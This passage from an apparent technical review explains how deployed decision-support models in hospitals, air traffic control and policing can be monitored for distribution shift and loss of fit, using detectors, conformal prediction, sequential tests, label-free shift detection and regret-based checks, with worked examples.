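Suppose operators catch 30 of 50 planted errors, so h is about 60%, while f is 10% and the override rate is 17.5%. The formula then gives a misalignment rate of 15%. With only 50 planted errors, h could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so misalignment could be between about 12% and 21%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that something had changed since the tool's misalignment rate was 5%.

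Planting errors to test operators is safer in a simulator or on past cases, because in live work someone must be ready to intercept a bad recommendation before it harms anyone. Operators who know about the test may also be more alert than usual. Wrong goals are much harder to plant than wrong predictions. Anyone can change a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 50%, but the organisation must find out what margin a controller wants before it can plant a turn that leaves too little.

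Operators also need to be able to object. In Duke Health's *Comment*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. When these conditions hold and operators have information besides the recommendation, a change in how often they override the tool is worth investigating. The change is most useful when managers compare the same kind of case under a similar workload and read operators' comments or ask for their reasons. Even then, it could reflect either worse predictions or a new goal.

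A steady or low override rate is much weaker evidence that all is well, because operators cannot override a recommendation that never appears. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults in hospital alert systems were widespread and often lasted a long time, and that missing alerts were particularly hard to detect. The cases that the first Epic sepsis model missed, for example, could not have produced any overrides.

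Operators may also accept a recommendation they disagree with because the difference is too small to be worth correcting. A controller who wants 9 miles between two aircraft may accept 6.5 all afternoon because the sector is busy and 6.5 is safe. To find these disagreements, an organisation can ask operators to record their own choice before they see the tool's, in a small sample of cases where there is time. This procedure did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment, but it would have been useful for monitoring, because in the last block their first answers contradicted the failing system more often than their final answers did.

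## Can a tool recognise a case it was not validated for?

Operators often don't notice when a tool no longer fits the situation, so developers have tried to make software check each case before showing its advice. The most direct check compares the case with the conditions declared for the tool.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a check for software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The declared limits describe a cone of normal approaches. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. Before an image reaches the model, a program compares the aircraft's position and attitude with these limits and rejects the image if any value falls outside them.

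Engineers can verify such a program because every step is an explicit rule. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) reports flight tests in which monitoring the limits appeared to help both performance and safety. But the program can only check conditions that someone has thought of and a sensor measures, and nobody can think of them all. The runway limits also required clear daylight, but the program could not check that because the dataset had no weather records.

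A warning issued only when an aircraft crosses a limit may come too late for an orderly handover. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn to predict from a sequence of observations that a system is about to leave its limits.

### Measuring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags it if the score passes a threshold, so nobody has to list the unusual conditions in advance. Dario and colleagues adapted a simple version from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on air taxis. The detector measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flags the image if any of them is more extreme than in nearly all the training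 images.

Other detectors use the model's internal calculations. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Let z be the features of a new image, μ the average features of a class of training images, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations between the new image and the average. With many features, a difference counts for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. An even simpler detector flags the image when the model's highest probability for any answer is low.

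Dario and colleagues tested three checks on 2,212 synthetic runway images, 20.2% of which the model got wrong by a strict standard. The third check flagged images whose internal features fell outside the ranges seen in images the model got right.

| Check | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared limits | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
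| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the checks caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the combination was only slightly better than chance. The model was still wrong on 18% of the images that passed. The image check was deliberately simple, and declared limits are meant to enforce the intended conditions rather than predict errors. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that such checks reject too much for safety-critical use.

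The same experiment shows that a new kind of input does not always need different advice. In the heaviest simulated fog, the model still located the runway correctly in 71% of images. The image-property check rejected 95% of the images in that fog. The check correctly flagged the images as unusual, but most of the rejected answers were correct.

### Results on medical images

In hospitals, the novel cases that are hardest to recognise are those that resemble the training data, such as a new type of cell on a familiar kind of slide. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and body scans. On the novel images closest to the training data, the best detector had an average AUROC, a measure of how well it separates novel images from familiar ones, of 0.96. The next best averaged 0.81. Using the model's own confidence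 to detect novel images gave an average of 0.53, barely better than chance.

The leading detector's developers set its weights using examples of novel images, an advantage it would not have in an unforeseen situation. Gutbrod and colleagues also call its results potentially misleading. The detector relied heavily on differences in imaging equipment, and it did much worse on a new cell type from the same scanner and institution.

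Confidence failed to flag unfamiliar images partly because the model was sometimes surer of its answers on them. When it identified an instrument as a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on images of the kind of surgery it had trained on and 94% on images of robotic surgery on pigs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of failure is fundamental, because a model can be unsure about a familiar case or sure about a new one. They find that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem.

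Detectors that use internal features have a different weakness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on images with unfamiliar marks, including ink on photographs of skin. Most detectors were better at finding marks that resembled the part of the image the model had learned to use. With a model trained on reddish skin lesions, a Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. The inks that were harder to detect still lowered the model's accuracy, black by 9 percentage points and purple by 20.

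Anthony and colleagues suggest that changes in ink colour lie largely along directions in which the features vary a lot. The Mahalanobis formula gives those directions little weight. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors, but a developer must first know that colour is the problem.

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes in scanner settings, using CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. The models predicted outcomes such as survival time. Standard detectors had average AUROCs of about 0.41 to 0.55, and some tended to rate familiar scans as more unusual than changed ones. A detector designed for survival models scored 0.56 to 0.59.

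The ease of detecting a change was also only weakly related to how much accuracy the model lost. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy by concordance, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. Thicker scan slices lowered concordance only from 0.658 to 0.657 for predictions of overall survival, while longer exposure times lowered it from 0.891 to 0.593 for predictions of whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body. Across all 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the correlation between lost accuracy and the best detector's performance was 0.26. Each test set had 100 scans, so the individual figures are imprecise.

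A declared limit would have worked much better here, because the scan files record all four settings the researchers varied. In the slice-thickness test, a rule that accepted only 2 mm slices would have identified every changed scan. When developers can name and measure a condition, they have little reason to make a detector infer it from the image.

### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

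Better detectors will help, but none can work for every kind of novel case. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no learning procedure trained only on familiar data can approach the best achievable performance for every combination of familiar and novel data.

One reason is that a new kind of case can look identical to a known one. Suppose a new disease sometimes produces a rash that looks exactly like that of a familiar disease. Whether to flag that rash depends on how common the new disease is, and the old photographs contain no information about that, however many there are.

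Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a detector can't always learn to distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones, even when the two never overlap, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them. They also proved that a detector can succeed if every novel input is more than some known distance from all familiar ones. It can accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. This detector never accepts a novel input, and it rejects familiar inputs less often as the training data grow.

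That condition is plausible when a chest X-ray model receives a photograph of a cat, but much less so when it receives an X-ray from a slightly different machine. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm." A detector's test results therefore apply only to the kinds of novelty it was tested on, just as a tool's validation applies to the cases its developers tried.

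### Most warnings are false when novelty is rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose that 100 of a tool's 10,000 cases are novel, and that a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flagged cases (15%) are novel.

The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common novel cases are. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% and still catch 90 novel cases. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were novel and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

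Many detectors would do worse than this example. Gutbrod and colleagues report how many novel images each detector missed when 95% of familiar images passed. If the same rates held for 10,000 cases with 100 novel ones, the results would be:

| Detector | Novel cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, tuned on novel examples | 88 | 495 | 15% |
| Second best | 51 | 495 | 9% |
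| Model's confidence | 8 | 495 | 2% |

Whether a 15% chance that a case is novel is worth acting on depends on how long a check takes and how much time the operator has. The detector in the first example causes 5.5 needless checks for every novel case it catches. A surgeon planning an operation for next week might be willing to spend two extra minutes on each flag. An air traffic controller with 15 seconds to respond may have no time to investigate a flag, and about one recommendation in 17 would carry one.

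Operators who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss all alarms by habit, as hospital staff seem to do. If a controller dismissed nine flags out of ten without looking, only about 9 of the 100 novel cases would get the extra attention. The detector studies used stored images without operators, so they do not measure how often this would happen. Pooling novelty scores over many cases can reveal a gradual change, but it does not help the controller decide about the aircraft on the screen.

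Operators could also mistake the absence of a flag for approval of the recommendation, when only the input has been checked. In the example, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged cases are novel, but the tool can also be wrong about the familiar ones.

### Giving several answers

A tool can also express doubt by listing more than one answer. Conformal prediction chooses the list so that it includes the correct answer in at least a stated share of cases, such as 90%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version of the method. For a model that diagnoses skin conditions, it could work like this:

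1. The developer sets aside 99 photographs with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
2. Each photograph gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n photographs and a permitted error rate of α, the position is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
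4. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a patient a 55% chance of eczema, 25% of psoriasis and 12% of melanoma, the list contains eczema and psoriasis.

The method works even with a poor model, which produces longer lists. However, it requires the 99 photographs and the new one to be exchangeable. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that this means the distribution of the examples does not depend on their order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

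An unforeseen situation breaks this assumption. If a clinic buys a camera that makes the model less accurate, the new patients' scores will tend to rank near the top, and more than 10% of the lists will omit the correct diagnosis, although the screen will still show a 90% guarantee.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) demonstrates this with a tumour-detection model trained on slides from three clinics. Coverage fell short of the target on slides from two other clinics, and when the researchers changed the proportion of tumour images. Setting a new threshold with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. This repair is practical, but someone first has to realise that the images have changed and obtain correct diagnoses for a sample of them.

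The size of the failure is hard to predict from the size of the change. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, applied the method to eight supply-chain tasks during the Covid-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests that compare whole datasets detected a shift in all eight tasks, so they could not distinguish the harmless shifts from the serious ones.

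Each model's reliance on its single most important input was a better warning sign, and Lee could calculate it before deployment. Its correlation with lost coverage was 0.83, though one model that relied heavily on a single input lost almost no coverage. The measure worked for models built from a sequence of decision trees but much less well for neural networks.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all patients. In a test by Mehrtens and colleagues on seven skin conditions, coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for melanoma. A list can also be nearly useless when there are only two possible answers. A tool could reach 90% coverage by listing both "benign" and "malignant" for 90 out of 100 patients and only the wrong answer for each of the other 10.

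The coverage target also does not reflect the operator's goals. The list in the example left out melanoma at 12%, but a doctor who would refer anyone with a risk above 5% would want to see it. Hullman and colleagues point out that a list does not show how credible each answer is, so the doctor has to decide how to choose between them. In this case, the three probabilities would help the doctor more than the list, provided they were well calibrated.

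### Withholding the advice

A tool can abstain, meaning it gives no recommendation, when its confidence is too low. The developer uses cases with known answers to find a confidence threshold above which the tool reaches, say, 95% accuracy. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this method for selecting reliable predictions because conformal prediction gives no separate guarantee for single-answer lists. But this accuracy, too, can be expected only if new cases resemble the old ones, and the model that was 94% confident about unfamiliar surgical instruments would have been above many such thresholds.

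When a tool abstains, something has to replace its advice. When the eye-screening system in Thailand abstained, patients were sent to a specialist, which frustrated the nurses. In aviation, the replacement can be a simpler system that engineers can verify. Researchers He and Schumann at NASA's Ames Research Center describe a neural network that uses a camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the centre line of a runway. They combine it with a monitor and ways to reduce the risk when something goes wrong.

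A recommendation tool for air traffic control could fall back on a display that marks the headings leading to a conflict. The display relies on geometry, not on a model trained on past decisions, so unfamiliar traffic should affect it less. It would still be wrong if the aircraft's recorded position were wrong. The controller would also have to work out a solution, so the tool should stop making recommendations early enough to allow time for that.

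Whether a fallback helps overall depends on how good it is in the cases that did not need it. Suppose the tool's advice is bad in half of the 90 novel cases that the detector catches. Using the fallback for all 585 flagged cases then avoids bad advice 45 times and replaces good advice 540 times. If the fallback adds one mile to a route each time it replaces good advice, it is worthwhile only if avoiding one piece of bad advice is worth more than 12 extra miles. That is easily true if the bad advice risks a collision, but probably not if it only leads to an extra call to the next sector.

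### When the goal changes but the input does not

All of these methods use only the input and the model's response to it, so a change in what the operator wants does not affect their results. A control centre that starts to want wider margins would therefore get no warning. This is the central limitation of checking cases one at a time, and a more accurate detector would not overcome it.

The checks also miss anything the tool has no data on, such as calls to the next sector. They cannot detect when the correct answer for a familiar input has changed, as happened with some chest X-rays when Covid-19 appeared.

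Conformal prediction could use operators' choices in place of diagnoses, so that a list of turns would include the controller's preferred one 90% of the time. But if controllers began to want wider margins, their new choices would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones. The lists would then omit the preferred turn more often, and this change in preference would not be visible in the traffic data.

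Developers can let a tool check some of the operator's goals by making them inputs. For example, a control centre could enter its current preferred margin, and the software could withhold advice if the tool had been validated only for smaller margins. This works for goals that people can express as a setting and remember to update. It would not detect a controller's unstated preference for fewer calls on a busy night, which the developer could learn only by asking controllers or studying what they choose.

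## How can monitoring detect a gradual loss of fit?

A tool can become slightly worse at everything without any single case looking unusual. Suppose its error rate rises from 10% to 15% over a year. By the end, an operator who receives 20 recommendations a week would see about one extra error a week, which is hard to tell from bad luck. Pooling thousands of cases can reveal the change if there is something to compare the tool's output with. Outcome labels are the best comparison for predictions, but they often arrive late or not at all, and they don't show whether the tool's goal still matches the operator's.

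### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The simplest monitor counts errors. Suppose a hospital learns the outcomes of 400 cases a month and the tool's true error rate is 10%. The measured rates for two consecutive months can differ by 4 percentage points through chance alone. If the true rate rose by half a point a month, staff who compared each month with the one before would probably miss the increase, even though the rate would reach 16% after a year. Comparing each month with the validation result works better, because the difference from that result keeps growing.

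For a tool that outputs probabilities, staff can check calibration by comparing the expected number of outcomes with the observed number. If 400 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 80 should have the outcome, and if the tool is well calibrated, the observed number will usually fall between 64 and 96. Staff should check high and low risks separately, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a single total. The intensive care tool that Kopanitsa studied, for example, overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones.

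Another option is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Both poor ranking and poor calibration raise the score, so a higher score can indicate either problem but does not distinguish between them.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. If a hospital runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. The hospital could divide the 5% among the tests, about 0.1% each, but each test would then need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in simulations that such corrections made monitoring less sensitive than a method designed for continuous checking (*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting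 harmful distribution shifts*, 2021).

A sequential test remains valid however often anyone looks at the result. Suppose a tool's error rate should be at most 10%. The test starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 1.9 after each error and by 0.9 after each correct answer, and raises an alarm if the value reaches 20. When the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

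The value then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would make the game profitable on average. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the tool's whole life, instead of 5% at every check.

If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the value grows on average by

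0.2 × ln 1.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.9 = 0.044

per case. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3, so the alarm takes roughly 70 cases. A smaller bet, which multiplies by 1.18 after an error and 0.98 otherwise, is also fair at 10%. It is slower to detect large increases but better at detecting small ones:

| True error rate | Cases to alarm (1.9 or 0.9) | Cases to alarm (1.18 or 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Usually no alarm | 1,400 |
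| 15% | 450 | 390 |
| 20% | 70 | 180 |
| 30% | 25 | 85 |

The same idea works for calibration, where it can test whether the tool underestimates risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the test can multiply its running value by 1.8 if the outcome occurs and by 0.8 if it does not, which is fair if the prediction is right. The test does this for every patient, with multipliers that depend on the predicted risk.

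Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for uncertainty in the validation result. Their method calculates an upper limit on the tool's error rate in validation, and a lower limit on its error rate in use that stays valid at every check. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. In one simulation with 1,000 validation cases, the upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would go off only once the lower limit was more than about 7.5 points above the measured rate. A small validation study makes later monitoring less sensitive because it pushes the upper limit further above the measured rate.

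The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them or shifting the digits. Shifting the digits arguably looked the least serious to a human, but it was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points. A monitor that reacted to any change would have raised alarms for all three.

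### Declines that follow a long good period

The simple test is slow to detect a decline in a tool that works well at first. After 500 cases with a 5% error rate, the test's value will typically have fallen to about 0.000000000000002. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the test will need more than 800 cases to recover and raise an alarm, compared with 70 for a test that starts when the error rate changes.

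Averages taken since deployment have a similar problem. Suppose a tool errs in 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 30% of cases after that. Its overall error rate will not pass 15% until 334 cases after the change, even without statistical uncertainty.

One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test reaches the limit. With fixed multipliers, this is the same as resetting the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee is weaker because each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a limit of 20, the average time to a false alarm could be as short as 20 cases. Raising the limit to 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases before a false alarm, but detecting an error rate of 20% then takes about 160 cases instead of 70.

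*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a more general method for detecting when a change occurs. The more the change raises the tool's average loss, the shorter the expected delay in detecting it. A slow decline may therefore go on for a long time before it is large enough to detect.

### When few outcomes are known

All these tests need outcomes, which can be expensive to obtain. For example, a hospital may be able to pay a specialist to review only one scan in 16. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using another AI model to label the rest and correcting for that model's mistakes.

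Suppose the tool is wrong in 8% of 1,500 unreviewed scans, according to the second model's labels. In 100 reviewed scans, the second model's labels give an error rate of 7%, but the specialist finds 12%. Adding the 5-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 13% for the unreviewed scans. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor model adds little precision.

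In the experiments, each step supplied one case with a true label and 15 without. When the researchers gradually added noise to images, the tool's average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only true labels did so at about step 800. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the other method did so at about step 530. The combined method was therefore about 30 to 40 steps faster, which is a useful but modest gain. The default settings allowed a 25% overall chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have made every method slower.

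In the image experiment, a monitoring method that used no true labels raised no alarm. Zhang and colleagues explain that such methods can offer guarantees only if they make hard-to-check assumptions about the tool's calibration. For example, a tool that is 90% confident on average should be wrong about 10% of the time, but only if its confidence is still accurate, which is what the monitor is meant to test.

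### Warning signs that do not need outcomes

Even without guarantees, some warning signs are available immediately. Staff can track changes in the inputs, the tool's average confidence, and the missing and late data that accompanied falling calibration in Kopanitsa's study. They can also track override rates, though these have the limits described earlier.

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for comparing batches of data from different months or hospitals. It measures how much two distributions differ using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If the share of patients with no recorded blood pressure rises from 10% to 30%, for example, the distance is about 0.22. The distance does not show whether the change matters, which depends on how much a given tool relies on blood pressure. The software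 can therefore also train a simple model on each batch and test it on the others, to find periods in which old patterns no longer predict outcomes. This requires outcome labels.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested label-free monitoring on past records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Each day, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector compared the model's outputs on new data with those on the original data. The researchers then used the recorded deaths to check whether the model's performance had changed.

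The detector found differences between age groups, types of hospital and the places patients were admitted from. It also found changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for blood clots. It did not find a shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a test for heart damage. It found no shift for the Covid-19 pandemic as a whole, but when the researchers looked at 14 days at a time, it detected shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window can therefore hide a short disruption, but a short window contains fewer cases.

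Some of the detected shifts came with large drops in the model's performance for particular groups of patients. After the change in BNP testing, its AUROC fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system. A hospital that monitors only overall AUROC could miss a drop like this. However, dividing patients into many groups leaves fewer in each and creates more opportunities for false alarms.

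Subasri and colleagues also report that, during the pandemic, updating the model whenever the detector found a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged. The reported gain in AUROC, 0.44, is hard to believe. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, while most of the AUROCs the paper reports for groups of patients are between 0.75 and 0.87. Training on data from all the hospitals improved AUROC by only 0.04. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint, so the study is better evidence that updating helped than of how much it helped. The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings using the same period in which they measured the gain, which would exaggerate the benefit to expect in practice.

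### Why the kind of shift matters

An alarm from a label-free monitor does not reveal what has changed, and the wrong repair can do more harm than none. Suppose a tool estimates the risk of pneumonia from chest X-rays, and 10% of patients used to have it. The tool's scores then rise in a way that suggests the figure is now 20%. A standard correction multiplies each patient's odds by the ratio of the new odds to the old:

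(0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25

This correction raises a predicted risk from 20% to 36%. If pneumonia has become twice as common, 36% is right. But if a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, the original scores were already too high and the correction raises them further. In that case, the hospital should have adjusted the images or retrained the model, though neither would have helped with a real increase in pneumonia.

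In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) developed a way to tell these situations apart without outcome labels. It compares new images with reference images from validation, using both the tool's outputs and general visual features from a separate neural network. The two comparisons detect different kinds of change. Output comparisons found fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, while feature comparisons found fewer than half of the changes in how common a disease was.

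If either comparison finds a difference, the software estimates the new frequency of the disease and resamples the reference images to match it. If the visual features no longer differ, the software attributes the shift to disease frequency. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the software checks whether resampling has removed a difference in the outputs. If it has, the disease frequency has changed as well.

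The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by resampling real datasets to create known shifts. With 500 new images, the software correctly identified 85% of changes in disease frequency. It identified 89% of changes in scanner or image source with 500 images, or 250 four-image exams for mammograms. It correctly identified 85% of combinations of both kinds with 1,000 images. A clinic that takes 20 images a day would need 25 days to collect 500, and running the test every day would bring back the problem of repeated checks.

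Its categories also leave out changes in the relation between image and diagnosis. When Covid-19 changed the likely cause of patchy cloudiness on an X-ray, a hospital needed new diagnoses to learn the new relation. Roschewitz and colleagues add that their method does not distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients. It helps narrow down the cause, but staff still have to investigate before choosing a repair.

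### When the tool changes the outcome

Outcome labels can mislead too, because a useful warning may prevent the event it predicted. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a tool that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. When the predicted risk is high, a doctor may arrange a follow-up appointment within five days, which could prevent the return.

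Suppose the tool flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would be readmitted without follow-up. Doctors follow up 250 of those 300 and prevent 125 readmissions, so 175 patients return. The tool was right about 30% of the flagged patients, but only 17.5% are recorded as readmitted. The records have the opposite bias for patients the tool rates as low-risk, because doctors may still follow up the most worrying of them and prevent readmissions that would have counted as the tool's misses.

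This effect can also hide a real decline. Suppose the tool gets worse, so that only 200 of the next 1,000 flagged patients would be readmitted without follow-up. Doctors have also become less responsive and follow up with only 50 of these 200, preventing 25 readmissions. The other 175 patients return, so the recorded rate is again 17.5%, although the true rate without follow-up has fallen from 30% to 20%.

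The first step towards a remedy is to define what to estimate, which here is how often flagged patients would be readmitted if they received only standard care. Nobody can observe this directly for patients who had a follow-up appointment. A hospital could measure readmissions only among the flagged patients who had no appointment, but they are probably less ill, because doctors tend to follow up the patients who worry them most.

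If the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices, weighting can correct for this. Suppose half of the original 1,000 flagged patients are severely ill and have a 40% risk of readmission without follow-up, while the rest have a 20% risk. Doctors follow up 90% of the severely ill group and 70% of the others:

| Group | Flagged | Not followed up | Readmitted without follow-up | Weight per patient |
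|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 500 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Others | 500 | 150 | 30 | 3.33 |

Without weights, the readmission rate among patients without follow-up is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The weights make the patients without follow-up in each group represent the whole group, which gives (20 × 10 + 30 × 3.33)/1,000 = 30%, the correct rate.

This fails if doctors act on something missing from the records, such as a patient looking frail, or if they follow up every severely ill patient, leaving none on standard care to represent that group. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) identifies conditions under which a hospital can analyse patients on standard care without estimating how likely each was to receive extra treatment. The paper's main example is a sepsis alert that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and more often, so its predictions affected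 the outcome it was meant to predict.

A hospital could decide at random whether a small share of patients receive follow-up, so that the choice doesn't depend on doctors' reasons, and then compare predictions with outcomes among those who did not receive it. This is reasonable when the benefit of follow-up is uncertain, but no hospital could withhold antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis to test its software. Running a new version silently, as Dutta and colleagues did with a sepsis model, also avoids the problem, but only while nobody acts on its predictions.

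A hospital must also decide what counts as a failure. Feng and colleagues compare three criteria: the tool's average performance, its performance in each of several chosen groups, and whether its predictions are too extreme for any kind of patient. The third is the strictest and can detect a problem soonest, but the problem it detects might affect only a tiny group or have been there from the start. Average performance is easier to interpret but slower to reveal a problem.

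### Testing the decision instead of the prediction

None of these methods checks whether the tool's recommendation is still the best choice. Predictions can stay accurate while conditions change enough that a different decision would serve the operator better. Results can also get worse when no better decision is available.

*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with a city that has two police zones. A planner draws the boundary between them to balance response times against officers' workload. If calls increase evenly across the city, all officers become busier, but the old boundary is still the best one. If calls move from one neighbourhood to another, a different boundary may be better. A monitor that responds to any change in calls would raise an alarm in both situations, while an ideal monitor would raise one only in the second.

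The researchers' method, RADAR (Regret-based Assessment of Decision Adequacy and Risk), measures how much worse the current decision is than the best available one. Let f(z; X, θ) be the cost of decision z under conditions X, where θ describes how the decision-maker trades one goal against another. The gap for the current decision z₀ is

Δ = average of f(z₀; X, θ) − lowest average of f(z; X, θ) for any allowed z

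The difficulty is that θ is usually unknown. The police department's boundary is public, but the weight it gave to response times may not be written down anywhere. RADAR therefore works in three steps:

1. It infers θ from the decision in force. Using data from the time of the decision, it finds the trade-off under which that decision comes closest to being optimal. This is called inverse optimisation, because ordinary optimisation starts from the goals and finds the decision.
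2. It takes a random half of the recent data and finds the best decision under the inferred trade-off.
3. It uses the other half to estimate the gap between the old decision and the new one, and tests whether the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance τ.

Splitting the data matters because a decision fitted to one set of cases will look better on those cases than it really is. The test statistic is

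T = √m × (estimated gap − τ) / s

where m is the number of cases in the second half and s is the standard deviation of the cost differences. Suppose the old decision costs 3 points more than the new one on average over 400 cases, with a standard deviation of 8 and a tolerance of 2. Then T = 20 × 1/8 = 2.5. This is above 1.645, the limit for a 5% test, so RADAR would raise an alarm.

The researchers tested RADAR on artificial optimisation problems and then on a simulated shop that divides its space between clothing, footwear and accessories. Photographs of products represented demand. They compared RADAR with a test for any change in the photographs and with a test for a change in the cost of the current decision, which is similar in aim to Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which each test raised an alarm. Size measures how far demand had moved from its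 starting point, where 1 is the largest change tested:

| Change in demand | Size | RADAR | Any change | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different products, same best decision | 0.9 | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| New best decision, similar cost | 0.9 | 68% | 66% | 4% |
| New best decision, different cost | 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 94% |
| New best decision, different cost | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the three, only RADAR both mostly ignored the harmless change and usually detected the large harmful ones. It was less sensitive to the smaller harmful change in the third row, perhaps partly because it tolerated a gap of up to 10%. When a change affects both the cost and the best decision, simpler monitoring of results may give an earlier warning.

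### A police plan in Atlanta

The real case is the Atlanta Police Department's patrol plan from December 2011 to March 2019, which grouped 78 patrol areas (beats) into six zones. Zheng and colleagues inferred the department's trade-off between response time and workload from two years of data ending in December 2010. They then simulated quarterly checks, each using the previous 52 weeks of data and a tolerance of 20%. To allow for repeated checks, they divided a total false-alarm chance of 1% among the 38 checks.

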